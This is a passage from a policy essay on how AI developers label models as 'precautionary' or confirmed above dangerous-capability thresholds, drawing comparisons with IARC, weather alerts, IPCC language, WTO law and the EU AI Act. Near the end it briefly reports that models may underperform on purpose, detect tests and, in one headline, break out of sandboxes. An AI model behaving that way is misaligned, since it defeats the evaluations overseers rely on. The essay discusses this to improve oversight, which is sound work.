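Critics object that the public mistakes IARC's groups for degrees of danger. In *The Revised IARC Monographs Preamble Fails to Meet Current Scientific Benchmarks*, the American Chemistry Council blames IARC for "alarmist headlines" about shift work and very hot drinks, and argues that many of the agents IARC lists pose very little risk, if any. The council lobbies for chemical companies whose products IARC evaluates, but it is right about the headlines. When IARC placed processed meat in Group 1 in 2015, some newspapers compared bacon with cigarettes, which are in the same group. In explaining the classification, the World Health Organization cited estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide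 from diets high in processed meat and about one million from tobacco, roughly thirty times as many.

IARC has always answered that it grades evidence. In its general questions and answers, IARC (2018) explains that the criteria focus on "the strength of the available evidence", and that the effect on public health depends on exposure, which can be very high in a job such as firefighting even if few people do it. But IARC's own wording added to the confusion. According to its *Preamble* (2019), the series began in the 1970s with "carcinogenic risk" in its title. IARC changed the wording to "identification of carcinogenic hazards" only in 2019, and the cover of its 2018 volume on coffee still referred to "carcinogenic risks".

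Readers also misunderstood the move to Group 3. In the same Alberta Farmer Express article, an institute of six large European coffee companies summarized the 2016 result as "no negative relationship between coffee consumption and cancer". According to PBS in *WHO says no conclusive evidence that coffee causes cancer*, IARC had explained that such a ruling "does not mean that a substance has been proven to be safe". At the same meeting, the panel placed very hot drinks, above about 65°C, in Group 2A. A coffee drinker who read the groups as a ranking of danger would have concluded that coffee had become safe and that hot tea was more dangerous than coffee had ever been.

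Because the criteria were published, anyone could see which evidence had put coffee in Group 2B and what kind of study would take it out. But the criteria don't require anyone to do that study. A numbered scale can also lead readers to see a ranking of danger, even when it is defined as something else.

### Watches and warnings

WUOT's *Do you know the difference between a severe weather "watch* (2016), published by a public radio station in Tennessee, gives the US National Weather Service's definitions of a tornado watch and a tornado warning. A watch means that a tornado is possible in the area, while a warning means that one is happening or imminent and that people should take shelter immediately. Specialists at a national center in Oklahoma issue the watches, which cover a large area for a longer time. Warnings usually follow, sometimes a few hours later for the same storm, and cover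 a much smaller area.

The two words come close to the distinction between a precautionary and a confirmed designation, because they differ in how sure the forecaster is while the danger is the same. They also have an advantage over cancer classifications, because the doubt resolves within hours, when the storm either produces a tornado or passes.

In *Establishing a Baseline* (2017), Silva, Ripberger and colleagues surveyed 2,009 American adults about these alerts in June 2017. The respondents came from an internet panel chosen to match the population, and the researchers weighted the answers to improve the match. Each person read the definition of one randomly chosen alert, was asked whether it described a watch or a warning, and then answered questions about both.

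| | Watch | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the definition correctly | 77% | 82% |
| Mistook it for the other alert | 20% | 15% |
| Average estimate of the chance of a tornado in the area | 36% | 55% |
| Expected the tornado in less than an hour | 23% | 58% |

With only two alerts to choose from, some people must have guessed correctly. If everyone who chose wrongly was guessing, about as many guessed right, and the share who knew the answer was nearer 77 − 20 = 57% for the watch and 82 − 15 = 67% for the warning. These estimates are too low if some people were sure of a wrong answer instead of guessing, so the true shares probably lie between them and the original 77% and 82%. Before the test, about 85% of those asked about watches and warnings said they probably or definitely understood the difference.

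Respondents attached more certainty to a warning, by about 19 percentage points on average. But that gap is small for two words meaning "possible" and "happening or about to happen", and more than a third of respondents thought they would have between an hour and a day after a warning.

Other surveys found less knowledge. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, reports on Armstrong's study of parts of Tennessee, Missouri, Arkansas and Mississippi, which the Weather Service's Memphis office supported. Nearly half of the respondents could not accurately define a tornado warning. Only 11% gave the full definition, a tornado that someone has sighted or that radar has indicated, and another 35% gave half of it. The study covered 679 people, according to Newsweek. *Studying Levels and Perceptions of Severe Weather Preparedness in UTK Students* found that 21% of the University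 of Tennessee students surveyed did not know the difference between a watch and a warning.

The results are less contradictory than they look. Silva and colleagues tested whether people recognized a definition, and theirs included the advice to seek shelter immediately, which reveals the answer to anyone who knows that a warning is the more urgent alert. Armstrong's measure was stricter because it required people to name the criteria that forecasters use. Many who couldn't may still have known that a warning means they should take cover. However, Armstrong thought people commonly confused warnings with watches, which is the mistake most likely to get someone killed.

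Knowing the term doesn't determine how people respond, either. Silva and colleagues asked people who remembered receiving a tornado warning while indoors what they had done. 59% had monitored the situation without moving to shelter, 13% had carried on as before, and about 23% had moved to some kind of shelter. Asked how forecasters should balance missed tornadoes against false alarms, 59% of respondents leaned toward avoiding missed tornadoes and 41% toward avoiding false alarms. Nearly two thirds wanted forecasters to lean toward giving more information about uncertainty, even if that made the message less simple.

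The National Weather Service concluded that the main problem with its alert terms was the word "advisory." When it asked for comments on a reform, the National Weather Service (2020) explained that an advisory means a less significant event is happening or about to happen. An advisory is as certain as a warning but concerns a lesser danger, and it is more certain than a watch but less severe. Anyone trying to rank the three terms has to work out whether each one indicates certainty or severity.

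The service had commissioned research before acting, including a public survey published as part of its Hazard Simplification Project (National Weather Service, 2018). *Planned Major Change to NWS' Hazard Messaging Headlines* (National Weather Service, 2021), which announced the decision in March 2021, attributes "a major portion of the confusion" to the advisory headlines. People mixed these up with watches, and so misjudged both how severe and how certain an event was. The service would drop the word "advisory" and write most of those headlines in plain language, such as "HEAT: Heat index values up to 100F until 4PM".

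The National Weather Service kept its watches and warnings when it decided to replace advisories with plain language. Its *Advisory & Special Weather Statement transitioning to plain language* lists as a benefit that people will have only two terms to learn, because "the hazard is either possible or happening". A few advisories needed different treatment. The service decided to promote the Small Craft Advisory, an alert for small boats, to a warning because of the threat to life. It first planned to promote the Tsunami Advisory too, but later wrote that it was still considering the options.

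The reform has been slow. The 2021 notice set 2024 as the earliest date, and the National Weather Service's *Hazard Simplification Project*, a question-and-answer sheet, moved it to 2025. The service did rename its heat alerts in March 2025, replacing "excessive" with "extreme", as its *News Around NOAA* had announced. Even a modest change takes years of notice because thousands of broadcasters, emergency managers and computer systems depend on the service's terms.

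The service kept the two words that differ only in certainty and removed the one that mixed certainty with severity. Americans hear the remaining two on the radio every storm season, but the words still confuse roughly a fifth to a half of them, depending on how strictly their understanding is tested.

### Calibrated words in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, tried to make its language less vague by tying words to probabilities. In its reports, "likely" means a probability above 66%, "very likely" above 90%, "unlikely" below 33%, and "very unlikely" below 10%. Other terms cover the middle and the extremes, and each report includes a table of definitions.

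Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested whether readers understand the panel's probability terms as the panel does. They gave 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report to 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability they thought the authors intended, and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

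The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups. One saw only the sentences. Another could open the panel's table of definitions at any time. A third saw the panel's range printed beside each word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", and the fourth saw a narrower range within the official one.

When the sentences had no numbers, readers placed nearly every term closer to the middle of the scale. The table shows the median estimates, combining the two groups that had no numbers in the text and the two that did.

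| Term | The panel's meaning | Without numbers in the text | With numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Typical readers took "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to mean the same thing. A quarter of the volunteers interpreted "very likely" in one sentence about past temperatures as a probability below 70%. The researchers found it hard to believe that any of the panel's authors had meant that.

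The table of definitions helped only a little. Budescu and colleagues checked whether each reader's range for a word lay entirely inside the official one. Excluding one loosely defined term, 6.1% of the ranges did so among readers without the table and 13.5% among readers who could open it. Printing the numbers in the text helped more. It reduced the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41% and brought readers' interpretations closer together. Readers also gave narrower ranges when the printed ranges were narrower, so they noticed how precise a statement was when they saw the numbers.

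Some of the misreading may have come from how the sentences were worded. The researchers rewrote some of the panel's statements in the negative so that each of the four main terms would appear three times. This turned three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" into double negatives, such as one saying it is unlikely that future hurricanes will *not* become more intense. Some readers probably lost track of whether the sentence meant the event was likely or unlikely, which would push their answers toward the middle of the probability scale or past it.

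That objection doesn't explain the results for "very likely", and a much larger study found the same pattern. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. This time every participant had at least the panel's table, and half also saw numbers beside the words. In every sample, people took the statements to be closer to 50% than the panel intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news summary of the study, 27% interpreted the words as the panel does, and 40% did when they were given the numbers.

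The 27% is worse than it sounds, and also better. Somebody who picked numbers between 0 and 100 at random would land in the official range about 10% of the time for each of the two "very" terms, 34% for "likely" and 33% for "unlikely", which averages

(10 + 34 + 33 + 10) / 4 ≈ 22%.

Readers did barely better than chance by this measure. But the measure counts an answer of 88% for "very likely" as a failure, even though a reader who gives that answer has understood the sentence well enough for most purposes. It is safer to conclude that readers understand whether a calibrated word means likely or unlikely but miss most of its strength.

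Budescu took these findings to an IPCC meeting in Oslo in February 2016. He recommended printing a range of numbers whenever a report uses one of the terms, and letting authors narrow it when their evidence allows. He also recommended redefining the terms to match ordinary usage. He and other colleagues had derived such definitions from American readers' answers, then tested them on answers from Australia and Britain. About 40% of the Australian and British estimates fell within the new ranges, against 26% for the official ones. Some of that gain arose because the new ranges were wider. Wider ranges would also make "very likely" a weaker statement, so the panel would need another term for its firmest findings. In its 2021 report, the IPCC still defined its likelihood terms in a footnote.

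A numerical probability can still be ambiguous if the event it describes is vague. In 2009, Budescu and colleagues noticed that people assigned "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about the most extreme hot nights than in one about a specific rise in sea level. The sentences differed in other ways too, but the researchers suspected that a vague event makes the probability harder to interpret. They advised writers to define the event as exactly as possible before giving its probability. A reader of a phrase such as "cannot rule out significant help" must guess both what counts as significant and how probable it is.

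The numbers may also lack a single meaning. In the philosophy article *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, Dethier (2023) points out that the panel calculates its likelihoods with two kinds of statistics that define probability differently. He concludes that a likelihood term expresses only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis under whichever method the panel used.

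The companies define their capability thresholds in a separate document, which is close to the condition that barely helped readers in these experiments. Readers did better when the meaning appeared next to the word each time, but even then, more than half missed the intended range in the large study.

### Provisional measures in trade law

The World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, in force since 1995, covers the rules countries make to protect people, animals and plants from disease, pests and contaminated food. Such rules can also keep out foreign competitors, so Article 2.2 forbids countries from maintaining them without sufficient scientific evidence. As an exception, Article 5.7 allows a country to adopt a measure provisionally, based on the information it has, when the evidence is insufficient.

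The exception comes with obligations. A provisional measure is lawful only if it meets four conditions:

- The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
- The country bases the measure on the pertinent information that is available.
- It seeks the additional information needed for "a more objective assessment of risk".
- It reviews the measure in light of that information within a reasonable period of time.

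The first two conditions apply to a country's decision to act and the other two to its conduct afterward, so a country that acted reasonably at first can end up in breach by doing nothing more.

Japan banned imports of several kinds of fruit and walnuts from the United States and elsewhere to keep out the codling moth, whose larvae burrow into fruit. An exporting country could get the ban lifted by showing that a treatment, such as fumigation, killed the moth. But Japan required separate tests for each variety, so a treatment that worked on one kind of apple had to be tested again on the next. The United States complained that the variety made no difference. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body agreed in *Japan – Measures Affecting Agricultural Products*, decided in 1999, that Japan was maintaining the requirement for apples, cherries, nectarines and walnuts without sufficient scientific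 evidence.

Japan had argued in the alternative that its requirement was a provisional measure. The Appellate Body held that the four conditions are cumulative, so failing one is enough to lose the exception, and that Japan had failed the last two. The measure depended on whether a treatment's effect varies from one variety to another, but the information Japan had gathered did not address that question. Japan also had not reviewed the requirement within a reasonable time.

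The Appellate Body declined to set a general deadline. A reasonable period depends on the circumstances, including how difficult it is to obtain the missing information and what the measure is like. Japan's duty to review had existed only since the agreement took effect in January 1995, so Japan had taken about four years at most. That was too long in this case because the information would have been relatively easy to collect. Japan abolished the requirement by the end of 1999.

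A later dispute made the exception harder to invoke. Japan also restricted American apples to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees, and in 2003 the Appellate Body ruled on whether Article 5.7 could justify the restriction. It distinguished scientific uncertainty from insufficient evidence, meaning evidence that doesn't allow an adequate assessment of the risk. Scientists had studied fire blight for a long time and produced plenty of evidence, so Japan could not rely on the exception merely because some doubt remained. Without this distinction, a country could keep a provisional measure forever, since there is always some doubt.

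Enforcement is the weak part. Nobody routinely checks provisional measures, and only another member government can bring a case. Japan's requirement came under review because American fruit growers were losing sales and their government was willing to litigate for them. The Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new members, so a government that loses before a panel can now often stall the case by appealing.

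Even so, "provisional" carries an obligation in Article 5.7 that it usually lacks elsewhere. Whoever adopts a provisional measure must seek specific information, and a tribunal can find that they did not. Anthropic wrote that it "may" remove the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 if it found that the model had not passed the threshold, but nobody outside the company could require it to gather the evidence.

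### The European Union's presumption of systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also lets an authority act before the evidence is conclusive, but it puts the burden of proof on the model's provider. Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, have extra duties if their models pose "systemic risk". They must evaluate the models, test them with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering.

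Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because these are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), unless the provider shows otherwise. Computation is a rough proxy for ability, but a company can estimate it before training ends, and using it doesn't require agreement on what a test score means.

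Article 52 lets a provider contest the presumption. The provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. With the notification, it may submit arguments that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, the model counts as one with systemic risk.

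The Commission can also designate a model below the computation threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It relies on criteria in an annex to the Act, such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. Article 52 sets out a reassessment procedure only for models designated this way. The provider can request reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

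The trade agreement requires the government that imposes a provisional measure to look for the missing evidence, whereas the AI Act requires the company that bears the duties to supply it. The AI Act's rule makes sense because the company has the model, the test results and the money to run more tests, while the Commission has little of this at the start. Because a successful argument would free the company from legal duties, it also has a reason to look for evidence, which Anthropic lacked with Opus 4.

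But a provider gains from evidence that its model is harmless and nothing from evidence that it is dangerous, so this route produces information only when a company expects to win. A company that already accepts the duties, as the largest developers have largely done, may never argue at all, and then nobody has to establish whether the model has the capabilities that the law presumes. The amount of computation used to train a model also never decreases, so the model stays above the threshold even after newer ones have far surpassed it, unless the Commission raises the threshold or accepts an argument.

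The AI Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, but not to record how each model was added. A model that the law presumes to be highly capable can therefore appear beside one that the Commission has examined, under the same label. For companies, the presumption leaves less doubt about their duties than a precautionary label does, because the Act attaches the same duties to presumed and proven models. OpenAI and the Midas Project could argue about which safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex required because the duties came from OpenAI's own framework.

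## Whether recording certainty reduces inflation

Developers made each of the eight designations below when they could not tell whether the model met a threshold. The sixth column gives each designation's status in December 2026.

| Model and subject | Words used | Evidence at the time | Safeguards | Stated way to settle it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, weapons, May 2025 | "Precautionary, provisional" | 2.53-fold uplift in a planning trial, close to the 2.8-fold limit; mixed scores elsewhere | ASL-3 Standard | "May remove or adjust" them if the model is below the threshold; no date | Open |
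| ChatGPT agent, biology, July 2025 | "Treat" as High | Scores close to o3's; good ratings from specialists | High safeguards | None | Open |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, CBRN, August 2025 | "More evaluation needed" | Specialists saw substantial uplift at some stages | Filters, monitoring, account bans | More evaluation | Withdrawn in November 2025 |
| GPT-5, biology, August 2025 | "Treat" as High | Scores about level with o3's | High safeguards | None | Open |
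| GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity, February 2026 | "Treating" as High | Passed all three tests that a High model would have to pass | High safeguards, without those against misalignment | None | Open |
| Claude Mythos 5, known weapons, June 2026 | "Treat" as CB-1 | Strong results beside earlier models that Anthropic had not cleared | ASL-3 protections | "Compelling evidence to the contrary" | Open |
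| GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity, August 2026 | "Cannot rule out" Critical | A few days of tests and expert assessments | Paused work, universal monitoring, tighter security | Further testing | Confirmed after 25 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, biology, September 2026 | "Precautionarily treated" as High | Passed three of four tests | High safeguards | Laboratory studies might change it | Open |

Developers have settled two of the eight cases, one in each direction. Five of the six open cases concern biology or chemistry, where settling the question would require laboratory evidence. There are also more open labels than the table shows, because later models inherit them. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that it was treating GPT-5-Codex, a coding version of GPT-5, as High in biology "like GPT-5".

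### When a doubt is worth acting on

A developer that can't tell whether its model is dangerous can still work out whether to protect it. Suppose the safeguards cost C, which includes staff time, computing and the legitimate users they turn away. Suppose also that they prevent a loss L if the model really has the capability, and that the probability of this is p. Without safeguards, the expected loss is p × L. With them, the developer pays C whether the model is dangerous or not. The safeguards are therefore worth applying when

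p × L > C, or p > C / L.

If the loss would be 20 times the cost of the safeguards, C/L is 0.05, and the developer should apply them to any model with more than a 5% chance of having the capability, even if the model probably doesn't have it.

Now take an invented developer with this ratio and ten models, whose probabilities of having the capability are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95. The rule puts safeguards on the last seven. If the developer calls a designation "confirmed" at 0.90 or more and "precautionary" below that, the models divide as follows:

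| Label | Models | Expected number with the capability | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.06 | 2% |
| Precautionary | 5 | 1.50 | 30% |
| Confirmed | 2 | 1.85 | 92.5% |
| All designated models | 7 | 3.35 | 48% |

If the developer used a single label for all seven models, a regulator could assume that each was only slightly more likely than not to have the capability. With tags, the regulator knows that two of the models almost certainly have it and that most of the other five probably don't.

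Waiting for confirmation would also be expensive in this example. Let C be 1 and L be 20. Protecting seven models costs 7, and the other three leave an expected loss of 0.06 × 20 = 1.2, for a total of 8.2. Protecting only the two confirmed models costs 2 and leaves an expected loss of 1.56 × 20 = 31.2, for a total of 33.2. Protecting all ten would cost 10, so excessive caution would be much less expensive than waiting for confirmation.

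But tags don't change any of these totals, because the same seven models get the same safeguards whether or not the developer says how sure it is. A tag is useful only if readers use the information, or if it makes a developer willing to act on a model at 0.10 that it would otherwise never have publicly called dangerous.

### What the example assumes

The example's most important assumption is that the developer tags honestly. A developer that wants to avoid attention could call the models at 0.90 and 0.95 precautionary too. All seven designated models would then have the same tag, and 48% of them would be expected to have the capability. Readers who have learned that the tag means about 30% would be worse off than if there were no tags, because they would also assign 30% to the two models most likely to have the capability. A developer that wants to impress customers could instead call the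 model at 0.60 confirmed. The confirmed group would then grow to three models, and the share expected to have the capability would fall to about 82%.

Outsiders can catch this kind of cheating only if the developer or someone else eventually finds out which models had the capability. If the five precautionary tags were honest, there would be only about a 2% chance that four or five of the models had it, so that result would strongly suggest that the developer had claimed more doubt than it had. There would be about a 14% chance that none had it, which is too high for that result to prove that the developer had exaggerated the danger. Six of the eight real cases are still open, so nobody can yet say whether the companies use "precautionary" for models with a 10% chance of having the capability or an 80% chance.

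The example also assumes that the developer knows its probabilities, though no company has published any for these thresholds, and that safeguards work perfectly. If safeguards prevented only half the loss, the cut-off would double to 0.10, and protecting the model at 0.10 would no longer be clearly worth it. The loss from an engineered pandemic is also so large and uncertain that a developer could justify almost any ratio. The rule still shows why precautionary designations are reasonable, but a company can't use it to determine exactly when to start making them.

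### What tags have added

The best-supported argument for tags is that they let a developer act early. OpenAI stopped work with Astra that didn't meet its new controls, 25 days before it was ready to call the model Critical. Anthropic protected Opus 4 without waiting for a laboratory trial, which would not have settled the matter anyway. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned and more than 100 independent experts helped to shape, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The Safety Report takes no position on what companies should do, but it lists the precautionary releases of 2025 among the year's main developments.

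A skeptic can reply that early action requires a rule but not a label. Anthropic took protective measures without a precautionary label when it wrote sabotage reports for models it had not placed above its threshold for AI research, and again when it added filters to Claude Fable 5 while stating that the model was below CB-2. The label does add a public commitment. Once a company has announced that it is treating a model as High, outsiders can ask which safeguards it applied and complain if some are missing, as the Midas Project did.

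Defenders also argue that a tag preserves information that a bare label would lose. It does so for careful readers. Bengio and colleagues, for example, report that testing in 2025 "could not rule out the possibility" of meaningful help to novices, which repeats the companies' claim without overstating it. But the tag is less informative than it seems, because companies have used the same words for different situations. For Opus 4, "precautionary" meant real doubt about the model. For GPT-5, it meant preparation for later models. It was also used for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google DeepMind had placed below the threshold. In the example, these models could be at 0.40, 0.15 and 0.02.

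Anthropic's verbs are no more reliable. On 1 September 2026 it wrote in a summary that it "judged" Claude Mythos 5.1 to have CB-1 capabilities. Three weeks later, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it again wrote that "we treat" the model as having them, although it also reported that Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across its tests. If "judged" reported a finding, that finding should have carried over to a model so similar; otherwise, readers had for three weeks a confirmed designation that Anthropic hadn't meant to make.

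Tags are also supposed to keep the top label scarce, and OpenAI's Critical label has stayed scarce. By December 2026, OpenAI had confirmed Astra and its variant GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, after treating a long series of models as High. The label could easily have stayed scarce without tags, because Critical describes a much rarer ability than High and is much more burdensome to declare.

High is a better test because OpenAI has used its tag most at that level, and the distinction between precautionary and confirmed designations has blurred there. In its August notice about Astra, OpenAI described earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as having been "assessed at the High (rather than Critical) threshold". On 1 September, it again described GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model it had "treated as" High in cybersecurity. OpenAI may have confirmed some of the models in between, or it may have left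 the qualifier out. If readers can't tell how many High models are confirmed, it makes no difference whether confirmed ones are scarce.

### What tags have cost

The most common worry is that tags make designations too easy to make. In the example, C is the burden a designation imposes, and in practice that burden has been falling. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests the model blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic then recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and said the safeguards were as robust as before.

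Better safeguards help biologists and everyone else who was blocked by mistake, but they also lower the probability at which a designation is worth making. If C/L in the example fell from 0.05 to 0.015, the models at 0.02 and 0.03 would qualify too. The number of designations would rise from seven to nine, and the share of precautionary models with the capability would fall from 30% to 22%. So better safeguards alone can cause designation inflation, without any bad faith.

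The two confirmed models, however, would still be at 92.5%. Tags confine the inflation to the precautionary group, whereas a single label would fall from 48% to 38% for all nine models. This favors tags, but only as long as readers can tell the two groups apart.

A precautionary label can be easy to apply without being overused. OpenAI didn't apply the label to o3, which it later described as on the cusp of High, but within a few months began applying it to models of about the same ability. Under the rule, the mistake may have been leaving o3 unlabeled, even though the change looks like inflation when only the labels are compared. If o3 had a 15% chance of meeting the threshold in April 2025, it should have had the safeguards then.

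### Why provisional labels stay provisional

The six open cases are the strongest evidence for critics of tags. The label on Opus 4 had been provisional for 19 months by December 2026, and Anthropic had moved through several generations of models without resolving it. This is partly because the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues could neither confirm nor rule out the dangerous capability in the models of 2025, and a better trial would take longer and cost more. IARC similarly took 25 years to change its classification of coffee.

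The decision rule suggests another reason. Suppose a developer has already applied safeguards to a model and could buy a perfect test of whether it has the capability. If the model has it, the safeguards stay on and the test changes nothing. If it doesn't, the developer saves C by turning them off. The most the test can be worth is therefore

(1 − p) × C.

For the model at 0.40, that is 60% of the cost of the safeguards. The size of the possible catastrophe doesn't appear in the formula because the safeguards are already preventing it. Since the next model can reuse most of the safeguards, C for any one model may be close to zero, in which case the test is worth close to nothing. The developer would still have to pay for a trial that takes months and ends after the model is out of date.

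The formula also fits Astra's case. OpenAI's restrictions on the model were burdensome, so an answer was valuable, and it was easy to get because the model could attack copies of real software. One case can't separate the two explanations, but both predict that cyber designations will be settled faster than biological ones. GPT-5.3-Codex is a partial exception because OpenAI never settled its status, though its safeguards were also much lighter than Astra's.

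A tag may reduce outside pressure to find out whether a model is dangerous. It isn't what removes the developer's reason to run a rule-in evaluation, because the developer loses that reason when it applies the safeguards, whether or not it publishes anything. But governments, rival developers and people who release models that anyone can download also need to know whether systems of this ability help novices make weapons. They might press harder for an answer if a company had to claim either that its model was dangerous or that it wasn't, and a tag gives them a respectable reason to wait. No one knows whether they would have pressed harder, and Anthropic found that its uncertain results persuaded few governments of anything.

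### Unclear duties and lost qualifiers

The argument that tags leave a company's duties unclear relies mainly on the dispute over whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed safeguards against misalignment. This is weak evidence because the ambiguity was already in OpenAI's framework. The dispute was about whether a High rating in cybersecurity required those safeguards even without long-range autonomy, so a confirmed High label would have caused the same disagreement. *ChatGPT Agent*, a July 2025 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, complained more than six months before the dispute that the abilities triggering the misalignment safeguards were ambiguous, and that OpenAI didn't seem to measure autonomy, which appeared to be the main one.

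Tags could still create legal problems. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, and that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Each framework could at least state whether its duties apply to models of uncertain status, which would settle whether the fines do too.

The objection that has held up best is that qualifiers get lost in retelling. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) leaves "might" out of its headline, though its opening says ChatGPT agent *might* raise the risk. In February 2026 Fortune took Altman's unqualified remark about GPT-5.3-Codex to mean that this was the first model OpenAI *believes* is good enough to meet the description, just after quoting the company's post, which said it lacked definitive evidence. Companies also write "risk"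 in place of "capability". OpenAI's card for GPT-5-Codex calls the model "High risk" in biology, although the framework's High level measures what a model can do before any safeguards.

One reply is that tags can hardly make press coverage less accurate than bare labels would. A headline writer given "High" would write "High", while one given "treated as High" will sometimes write "High" and sometimes preserve the doubt. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of tags, because a company that couldn't use a tag might have waited for a finding before making any claim, and the headline would then have been true.

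The wording of the label also matters. "Treated as High" contains "High", so anyone who shortens it produces the confirmed label. Shortening "tornado watch" doesn't produce "tornado warning". The surveys found that many Americans still confuse the two terms, but that is because they misremember the definitions. Developers could avoid the shortening problem, with no drawback, by giving the precautionary status its own name. Google DeepMind's "alert" is such a name, though it means that a model is close to a threshold, not that there is doubt about whether the model has reached it.

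### Capability and safeguards in separate statements

The simplest remedy is to stop using one word for both a model's capability and its safeguards. A developer could write that it has not established whether its model meets the threshold, that it puts the probability between 10% and 40%, and that the High safeguards are in force either way. This would be hard to misread as a finding that the model meets the threshold. When OpenAI announced "mitigations for High capability" for GPT-5.4, it was clear about the safeguards but not about what it believed the model could do.

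Such a probability is only a judgment, as companies will object, but a developer that applies safeguards to one model and not to another has already made that judgment. Publishing the number only discloses it. Lawyers are likely to object more strongly, since a published 40% would be awkward evidence in court after an attack. That would push companies toward low numbers or none. A range is easier to defend than a single number, and a developer that had publicly put a danger at 40% would be harder to accuse of hiding it.

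Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows what graded confidence might look like. Its assessment of misaligned models divides the argument into numbered claims, most of which have a confidence grade in their headings. One main claim is that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It rests on four narrower claims, two graded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Critics can see that Anthropic considers its evidence from deliberately misaligned test models weaker than its experience with earlier models, and can challenge the argument there. The headings would be clearer with numerical probabilities, because readers of climate reports understood such words considerably better when the numbers appeared beside them.

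Stating certainty as a number would have helped with the threshold for automated AI research. In his newsletter review *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's claim that using the model internally doesn't double the pace of its AI research. He cites an estimate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Of 100 fits of the statistical model behind the estimate, 32 gave a factor of 2 or more. He concludes that Anthropic could not rule out a doubling.

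If those fits are read as a probability of roughly one in three, the result is far above the example's 5% cut-off, and a developer following the rule would have made a precautionary designation. That reading is open to doubt because the fits show how uncertain the speed of progress is, not how much of it AI caused, and the threshold concerns progress plausibly due to automation. The estimate could also be wrong in ways that refitting the same data doesn't reveal. Still, "about one chance in three that the pace has doubled, cause disputed" would have been more informative than Anthropic's statement that the pace had not doubled. Anthropic declared the threshold met in a stock-market filing a day later.

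### Evidence that would settle the matter

A precautionary designation means more if the developer names in advance the result that would end it. Only two of the eight cases in the table, Anthropic's designations of Opus 4 and Mythos 5, came with anything like a condition for removing the label, and neither condition named a test. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about judgments that a model is below a threshold. He agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but asks what higher number would have changed its mind. In Anthropic's published results, graders estimated that the participants' plans would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, and no plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a stated limit, nobody can say whether 30 days or a score of 5 would have been enough, and a company can decide after each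 result that the model still falls just short.

Companies have good reasons to keep their criteria vague. Detailed pass marks might help an attacker or encourage a developer to train toward the test, and tests become less useful over time, as the public question sets on biology did. A company can avoid some of these problems by filing its criteria with a government institute before it sees the results, which would keep the criteria secret but still commit the company to them.

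Evidence for confirming a designation is easier to specify than evidence for withdrawing one. A model can't fake a working exploit, but it can do badly on purpose or behave differently when it detects a test. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that suspicion of being tested was more common in the outputs of both versions of Claude 5.2 than in those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this made it harder to predict how they would behave in real settings. A failed test therefore supports withdrawal less well than it used to, and a developer promises too much if it commits to dropping a label after one low score. Conditions for withdrawal should probably require several kinds of evidence, including the views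 of experts who have tried to draw the ability out.

### A date for review

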